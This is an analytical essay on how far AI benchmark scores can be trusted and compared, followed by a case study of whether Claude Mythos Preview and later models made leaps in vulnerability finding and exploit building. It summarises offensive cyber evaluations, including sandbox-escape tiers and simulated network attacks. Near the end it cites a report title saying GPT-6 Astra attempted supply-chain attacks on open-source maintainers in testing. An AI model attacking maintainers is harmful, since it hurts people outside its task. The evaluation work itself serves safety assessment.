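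The correlations are also less certain than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate strongly. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the right order. Among the latest models, the order can depend on the subject. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's combined mathematics ranking but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

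The largest gap is that all of these correlations are between two benchmarks. Nobody has a comparable score for choosing good problems or building theories, so nobody knows whether the median of 0.68 would hold there. The most direct remedy is to have experts judge a small sample of the work the benchmarks leave out. In the invented example above, the model's success rate across the domain could be anywhere from 26% to 96%. If experts picked twenty tasks at random from the missing 70% of the work and the model succeeded at half of them, that range would shrink to roughly 46% to 77%.

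## Check that two scores come from the same test

Forecasts usually depend on comparing scores, but two scores with the same benchmark name can come from different tests. In October 2026, Morph listed three figures that could each be taken for the best score on SWE-bench Pro. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on a private set, while Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% came from a collection of developers' own figures. A newer release of the public tasks, with 642 tasks instead of 731, had also been out for a month.

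A reader can check seven things before comparing two scores:

| Check | How a difference changes the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the task set | Maintainers repair, remove or tighten tasks | Release number, run date and changelog |
| Number of tasks run | Evaluators skip tasks that don't work on their machines | The number of tasks behind the percentage |
| Model identifier and date | One name can point to different weights over time | A full dated identifier instead of a general name |
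| Reasoning setting | More thinking usually helps | The setting, and the average tokens per answer |
| API provider | Errors and cut-off answers count as failures | The provider's name and the error rate |
| Grader | It rejects good answers or accepts bad ones | The grader's version or judge model, and a sample of failed runs |
| Hardware limits | Runs end early for lack of memory or time | The limits, and how the failed runs ended |

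### Releases and missing tasks

The same model can score very differently on a new version of a benchmark. In 2024, reviewers filtered the original SWE-bench down to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, this doubled GPT-4o's score to 33.2% with the same scaffold.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench team, 2026). Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed much the same, but some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents still couldn't solve them, and some repairs removed credit for wrong solutions.

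Two scores with the same release number can also come from different tests. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 tasks had broken because a software package, website or API had changed after the release. Version 2.0 was therefore harder in the spring than at launch, so the date of the run matters.

Skipped tasks are usually a smaller problem. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI runs 484. The 16 that Epoch AI leaves out don't work reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved all the other tasks and none of these. The likely effect is much smaller. Without the 16 tasks, GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard would fall from 59.9%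 to 59.8%.

Readers can sometimes spot a mismatch from the score itself. On a 500-task test, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a score of 74.9% can't come from a single run of all 500. It must be an average over several runs or cover a different number of tasks.

### Epoch AI's re-run of SWE-bench Verified

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and re-ran the most important models. It called the result version 2.0.0. The same models scored significantly higher than before. Epoch AI gives no before-and-after figures, and because it made all three changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

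The new scaffold is a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools. Models can use two million tokens, plus 20 million tokens of history the provider stored from earlier steps, and they rarely reach either limit. They have no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. If that part is left in, a model can look up the answer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how a 40-billion-parameter model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by doing this.

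Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. If someone compares an older score they noted down with a new one, part of the apparent progress will come from the February upgrade. Even after the upgrade, Epoch AI's scores don't match those of developers. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* gives GPT-5.1's score as 68% in Epoch AI's setup and 76.3% in OpenAI's.

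### The same name can mean a different model

Developers often offer a model under a general name and later switch that name to new weights. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates the abilities of 733 model versions and counts each such update as a separate version. A preview can also differ from the released model, as may have happened with o3. Claude Mythos Preview had two checkpoints (saved states of the weights).

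The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers, so two scores at different settings differ in budget. Even when an evaluator reports the setting, the model may not have received it. Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss-120B at the low, medium and high settings through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, never received the setting, so the model performed the same there at all three.

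Epoch AI found that the largest source of errors in benchmark scores was the provider, the company that serves the model. It tested open models on GPQA Diamond through many of the providers that serve them. Some providers refused requests because there were too many, while others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the length they advertised. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

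Published scores should never vary that much. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a failed answer if it still returned an error after three retries, but it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who doesn't check for errors could still publish the 40%.

Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the established Qwen3. Serving bugs like these tend to disappear in the weeks after a model's release. The first independent scores for a new open model may therefore be too low, and a forecaster should check whether the evaluator has retested the model since.

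The interface used to send requests to a model can also change its score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one. For OpenAI's models, the choice of interface changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

The wording of the prompt and the temperature made little difference when Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across the different prompts and temperatures. The test has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything.

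An evaluator can test a whole setup by trying to reproduce scores that others have published. According to Epoch AI, this is slow and costly, and is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

### Graders that are wrong

Automatic graders make two kinds of mistake, and both can change the gap between two models. If a grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of wrong ones, a model that really solves a share c of the tasks gets

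score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports the company Datacurve's estimates of both rates for SWE-bench Pro. In a sample of 30 tasks, the benchmark rejected 24% of correct solutions (r) and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones (a). At those rates, a perfect model would score 76%, a model that solved nothing would score 8.5%, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7. The rates can't be exact for every model, since the best already score above 76%. The sample was also small, and Datacurve relied on a language model to decide which solutions were correct.

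A correct answer can be rejected because of its formatting, as with the three models that put their GPQA answers in the wrong format. Often the tests require something that the task description doesn't mention. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In another example, the tests cover three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one.

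Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict about details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

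Similar faults affect benchmarks for agents that use websites and desktop software. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, either because the agent had done the task (10.7%) or because the task was broken (4.7%). One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena. Dong and colleagues didn't check any runs marked as successes, so their figures can't show whether the scores were too low overall.

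Tests can also check too little. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that people who maintain the software reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected about half. Maintainers also care about things such as code quality, so the rejections don't necessarily mean the tests were faulty. But a pass rate on SWE-bench Verified clearly overstates how often an agent produces code that a project would accept.

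### When the best possible score is below 100%

Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were faulty, which would put the maximum at 90% to 95%. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty, the maximum would be 83.6%.

In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Vals AI said it had stopped testing new models because of saturation, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate models. If Claude Opus 5 attempted all 500 tasks, it failed 15, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considers faulty.

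A strong model may sometimes guess from the style of the surrounding code what the hidden tests require. It may also have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning contained details of a later release of the software, including the name of a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall original fixes or task texts word for word. A score above the supposed maximum is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but not proof of it.

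OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, so the highest possible score isn't simply 70%. Forecasters who fitted a curve to scores from those eight months would have to guess how many of the remaining 20 points any model could gain.

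### Memory and time limits

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that its own infrastructure was causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks in the same scaffold with six computing resource settings, ranging from exact enforcement of the benchmark's recommended limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

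Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with two memory settings: the amount reserved for it and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use above that figure was enough to end a run. The official leaderboard uses a provider that allows such spikes.

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
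|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With further increases, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory must also have let the model use methods that need a lot of memory.

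In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, a tight memory limit can end a run that could have succeeded. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any code. Other models write the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Tight limits therefore favour models that happen to use methods that need little memory, and could change which of two models scores higher.

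Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models, but hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead below 3 points on an agent benchmark unless the setups are documented and matched.

Time limits can matter more than memory limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both from Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because a handful of tasks had kept running out of time. A slow provider uses up part of the time allowed, so the same model can score lower on a busy day. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a scaffold called Terminus-2, mainly because Codex was faster. Most of the gap disappeared when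 they allowed up to 32 times as long.

### Developers' own scores on GPQA

Despite these possible differences, developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond were close to independent ones. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For Grok 4, the two scores were 87.5% and 87%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

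The test could have missed small differences. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The average gap for the seven was about 1 point, which could be due to chance or slightly better settings but is too small to affect most forecasts.

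Even on GPQA, some scores disagree. Epoch AI's comparison included only one model per developer, so it left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores differ by ten points. GPQA is also easy to reproduce, since a model only has to read a question and choose an answer. Scores for agents may not agree as closely, as GPT-5.1's gap of about eight points on SWE-bench Verified shows.

### What to do when the versions differ

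The best solution is to run both models on the same version. If that costs too much, an evaluator can run them on only the tasks that the two versions share. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 share 61 unchanged tasks. Rerunning these is safer than reusing old results, because the software the tasks depend on may have changed. At a success rate of 50%, a score on 61 tasks has a standard error of 6.4 points, so only a fairly large difference would be clear. The unchanged tasks are also easier than the full set, since 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard.

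If nobody can run the old model any more, a forecaster can link the versions through other models that evaluators have tested on both. From their 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues fitted the line

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × (score on 2.0)

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would score 64.5% on the new one on average, but individual agents can be far from this average. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the average for its old score. Someone who compared its converted score with a newer model's actual score would have mistaken those 7 points for progress, so a small difference between a converted score and an actual one is weak evidence of progress.

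A link also needs suitable models. If the scores scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the slope has a standard error of roughly

σ / (s√n)

where n is the number of models and s is the spread of their scores on the old version. Ten models with nearly equal scores therefore say little about the slope, while a few models from weak to strong can say more. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends choosing such models in advance, from several developers and across the whole range of scores. It links the two versions of METR's time horizon through seven models and finds a slope of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. A doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so joining the two series without a correction would make progress look faster than it was.

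With enough overlap, the same idea extends to many benchmarks at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* places all its model versions on one scale through models that evaluators tested over several years. For example, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 tests from 2024 to 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does something similar with average scores, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its weight without adding any data.

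Some scores should not be compared at all. MMLU-Pro has a similar name to MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but it has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* warns against treating it as a new version of MMLU, even though six models have scores on both. A forecaster should also leave an old score out of the trend if it has no release number or setup details and the model is no longer available to run again, because any correction would be a guess.

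## Judging a cyber claim: was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held back its general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic wrote that AI models had become strikingly good at spotting vulnerabilities (exploitable software flaws) and working out how to exploit them, and that the new model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected a rival to release a model with similar abilities in another 6 to 18 months.

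Within a month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good. A blog post from May 2026, *How good is Mythos?*, sets out the sceptics' case. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. The post pooled the available cyber tests and estimated that Mythos was 0.75 months ahead of the trend set by earlier models and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

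The tie with GPT-5.5 doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because two models can both be far above the trend. The estimate of 0.75 months is the more serious objection.

The size of a leap also depends on which model it is measured against. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, counted how many of 898 vulnerabilities each model could exploit. Mythos exploited 157, about ten times as many as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (15), about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (54), the best earlier model in the test, and about 30% more than GPT-5.5 (120).

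### Two checkpoints with one name

Some of the sceptics' figures came from an early, weaker checkpoint of the model, which AISI tested in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Completing it was a smaller advance than it sounds, because the checkpoint averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose best attempt had already reached step 28. The checkpoint never completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

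The organisations in Project Glasswing received a later checkpoint, which Epoch AI calls the April version in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the April version was much stronger. A Microsoft test that put Mythos exactly on the trend also used the early checkpoint.

AISI published results for the newer checkpoint in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the figures the sceptics used.

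The result on The Last Ones isn't enough by itself to show that the April version was better than GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, the 30-point difference has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 21 points. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because every other model failed all ten of its attempts. If the April version, the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good, the chance that all three successes in their 30 attempts would come from the April version is about 3%.

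The tie on AISI's networks largely disappears once the versions are separated, but ten attempts per model are too few to show how big the gap was.

### What each test measures

Anthropic's claim covered two abilities: finding vulnerabilities that nobody knew about, and building exploits, which turn a vulnerability into a working attack. People often read it as a claim about a third ability, which is breaking into systems that someone is actively defending. The tests in the dispute measure different parts of this:

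| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag suites | Find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system | Large programs and long attacks |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Carry out a whole attack on a small network, starting from inside it | Active defenders and getting in |
| CyberGym | Make a program crash using a vulnerability described in the task | Finding the vulnerability and building a full exploit |
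| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible with a known vulnerability, with defences on | Finding the vulnerability |
| ExploitGym | Build a full exploit for a known vulnerability, usually with defences off | Finding the vulnerability |

None of them tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in large, real programs. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this that still had room for higher scores.

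They also give little evidence about defended systems. AISI's two networks had no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. ExploitBench leaves a program's built-in defences on, but these protect only that program and don't respond to an attack as a security team would.

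### How easy tests hid the gap

*How good is Mythos?* calls CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump. CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities, so luck has little effect on the score. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, but Epoch AI thinks there is much less room for improvement than that score suggests. About 5% of the tasks describe the vulnerability too vaguely, which lowers the maximum to about 95%. The instructions also don't make clear that a crash counts only if the assigned vulnerability caused it. Anthropic reported that frontier models cause some crash in at least 95% of the tasks, so many of the remaining failures may be crashes with a different cause.

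CyberGym also stops at the crash, which is an early stage of building an exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures the later stages as well. It includes 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program checks each submission for 16 capabilities, arranged in tiers. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which each model reached a given tier at least once in three runs. All runs used the same scaffold and a limit of 300 turns.

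| Furthest stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain limited control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gain control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run any code the attacker chooses | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The three models would score the same on a test of the first stage. Mythos leads GPT-5.5 by a factor of 1.4 at the second stage, which is roughly what CyberGym measures, and by a factor of ten at the fourth.

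Other published figures for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench differ from these. It reached the top tier on one vulnerability when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, and the benchmark's online leaderboard lists two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, writes that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox about half the time, which contradicts the 2 of 41 in the paper. Bugcrowd may have mixed up the tiers, since GPT-5.5 gained limited control inside the sandbox on 22 of the 41 when the scaffold gave it occasional reminders. Mythos reached the top tier on 18 without reminders, 16 with them and 21 across both sets of runs, all far more than the one or two counted for GPT-5.5.

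ExploitGym gives a more mixed picture. The same runs produce very different gaps depending on what counts as a success:

| What counts | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit using any vulnerability | 226 | 210 | 1.1 |
| An exploit using the assigned vulnerability | 157 | 120 | 1.3 |
| The same, when repeated with defences on | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |

The second row gives the official scores. Both models exploited 91 of the vulnerabilities, Mythos exploited another 66 and GPT-5.5 another 29. The difference of 37 has a standard error of about √(66 + 29), or 10, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 22 successes to Mythos's 12. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced ability.

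The two models' protocols also differed slightly. Mythos ran in Claude Code with an extra instruction file, and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. Anthropic ran the Mythos trials. Only a Claude model judged whether Mythos's exploits used the assigned vulnerability, while most other models had two judges. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used a different vulnerability. At that rate, about five of Mythos's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

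Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos when it came out. Both of these benchmarks appeared in May, about a month after Mythos. The sceptics had used the public tests available to them, most of which could no longer separate the two models.

### What the same money would buy

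ExploitBench limits the number of turns, which avoids penalising slow or expensive models but also lets an expensive model spend more. The average run cost $204 with Mythos, $51 with GPT-5.5 in the standard scaffold and $10 with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Three attempts by Mythos at one vulnerability therefore cost as much as about 60 by GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Nobody has published the results of 60 attempts. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models got stuck with very different numbers of turns left, so a longer run would probably not have helped them much, but many fresh runs might. The one top-tier success in Codex came from a single run that cost $17.80, after GPT-5.5 had failed to reach that tier in the standard scaffold.

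On The Last Ones, AISI gives every model the same number of tokens. *How good is Mythos?* compares models by estimated cost instead, which favours GPT-5.5 because it was four to five times cheaper per token. That comparison used the early Mythos checkpoint. For the April version, the evidence shows a large lead per attempt but doesn't settle whether Mythos also leads per dollar. Performance per attempt will matter to a state that wants one working exploit for an important target, while performance per dollar may matter more to a criminal group attacking thousands of low-value targets.

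More time could also have widened the gap. When Wang and colleagues raised ExploitGym's limit from two hours to six, Mythos kept finding new exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes. They didn't run GPT-5.5 for six hours, so we don't know whether it would have kept up.

### More vulnerabilities found, with more money spent looking

The main evidence on finding vulnerabilities comes from public records. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded in the software of 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. It expected these numbers to keep growing because vulnerabilities are often recorded some time after they are discovered. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the rise as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale.

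The rise coincided with Mythos, but spending on the search went up at the same time. The number of vulnerabilities found is a product:

vulnerabilities found = money spent × vulnerabilities found per dollar

Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had its own programme. If these organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching as in 2025, the extra spending could explain the May figure without any increase in vulnerabilities found per dollar. Even if the number found per dollar stayed constant, the model could still be better, because the easiest flaws are found first and each further one should cost more to find. An analyst would need to know what the organisations spent to work out how much of the rise came from Mythos, and Epoch AI notes that even the price of the free credits is unclear.

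The organisations' own reports have the same problem. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models. Anthropic had given both organisations free access.

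The sceptics' best-known example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It is one of the most thoroughly audited programs, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four problems that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than the earlier tools.

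That result has two possible explanations. Curl may have had so few flaws left that even a perfect tool would have reported very little, or it may have had more that Mythos missed. Epoch AI leans towards the first explanation and infers that earlier AI tools were already very good. One project can't settle the question, and Mythos was at a disadvantage because it searched after the earlier tools had found the easier flaws.

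The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as found by Mythos. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this is only weak evidence that the small models could have found the flaws themselves.

A controlled comparison would give an old and a new model the same copy of a program and the same budget, and have experts confirm what each one finds. A private Anthropic test comes closest, but it tests finding and exploiting a vulnerability together and has no published score for GPT-5.5. The lowest level of success is a crash, which Mythos Preview caused in 76.7% of cases and the later Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

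Epoch AI concludes that Mythos and earlier models were all very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages can matter a lot, because people have to check every report. But the half of Anthropic's claim that concerns finding vulnerabilities remains unproven, and the 262% rise does not measure how much better the model was.

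### Epoch AI's cyber index

To measure the overall jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber-ECI, which is a cybersecurity version of its general capability index. On this scale, the April version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

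Most of the benchmarks in the index count a single attempt, but one counts success in any of 8 attempts, another in any of 12, and another in any of 16. The index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, so a generous rule mostly makes that benchmark look easier rather than making the models look more capable, provided that every model gets the same rule. Because the rules differ, though, a position on the index doesn't correspond to any particular budget.

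Epoch AI also adjusted some of the maximum scores. ExploitGym's researchers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities can be exploited, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%, or 584 of the 898. This raises Mythos's score from 17.5% to 26.9%. Any maximum of 50% or more gives much the same result on the index.

One of Mythos's scores seems to come from the wrong version of a benchmark. SCONE-bench tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos 100%, citing Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. That statement, by Cheng and colleagues, is about an updated version with only 12 contracts. The index therefore seems to compare Mythos's score on 12 contracts with other models' scores on 405. Epoch AI names SCONE-bench as one of four sources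 that contribute much of Mythos's lead, so it would be worth recalculating the index without it.

Other choices work against Mythos. The index leaves out Mythos's 3 completions of Cooling Tower, because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps. It also leaves out Anthropic's analyses of exploits for real software, in which Mythos did far better than earlier models.

*How good is Mythos?* points out that Mythos also looks further ahead of the trend because of how it is dated. Most models enter a trend on the day anyone can use them, but Mythos enters on the day Anthropic announced it to a few dozen organisations. If Anthropic had released the same model to everyone three months later, its lead would have been three months shorter.

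The sceptics' post estimates Mythos's lead at 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months, while Epoch AI's interval starts at 3 months. Both ranges allow for luck and for uncertainty in the trend. Neither allows for using a different checkpoint or a different set of benchmarks, and those choices account for most of the disagreement. Any interval that leaves them out is likely to be too narrow.

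Epoch AI's estimate is better for the model that Anthropic's partners used, because it includes the April version and the harder tests. Most of those tests measure exploitation, so the seven months apply mainly to building exploits. Anthropic was right on that narrower point. The sceptics were right that the early checkpoint was no better than GPT-5.5, and they may still be right about cost.

### How the newest models score

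Later models have overtaken Mythos. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this score combines five attempts per vulnerability. It is therefore fairest to compare it with Mythos's result of 21 of 41 over six attempts, rather than with Mythos's average score of about 60%.

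OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen some of these old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new set from 20 that became public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score fell to 39%. Harder vulnerabilities or a stricter rule may explain part of the drop. The 39% can't be a simple count of vulnerabilities exploited, since each of the 20 would be worth 5 points. Still, the 100% on the old set overstates how well the model does on vulnerabilities it hasn't seen.

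On ExploitGym, OpenAI reports scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos had scored 17.5% with a two-hour limit. Even if OpenAI allowed more time, it had probably caught up with Mythos on exploits by the start of September, less than five months after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had expected rivals to need at least six months.

A second comparison uses more closely matched protocols. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests long attacks from start to finish, and the company confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has only ten scenarios, but a doubling of the score is hard to attribute to chance.

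A newer test, Irregular's FrontierCyber, includes finding new vulnerabilities. It gives models a goal on current software and devices, with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Some challenges can be solved with known vulnerabilities, so the scores don't measure discovery alone, though GPT-6 Astra did find several flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular has published no FrontierCyber score for Mythos, so the test can't settle the dispute about Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities.

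AISI has moved on to better-protected networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary users would meet.

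These results matter more for judging whether models can attack defended systems than for judging Mythos. In April there was no good evidence that any model could break into a well-protected network, and by December two models had done it repeatedly in a simulation. It is still uncertain how strong a defence models can defeat. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, in tests led by experts, broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. Mythos had a real lead in building exploits, but it lasted only months, and a forecaster who had treated it as a one-off would have been badly surprised by the autumn.

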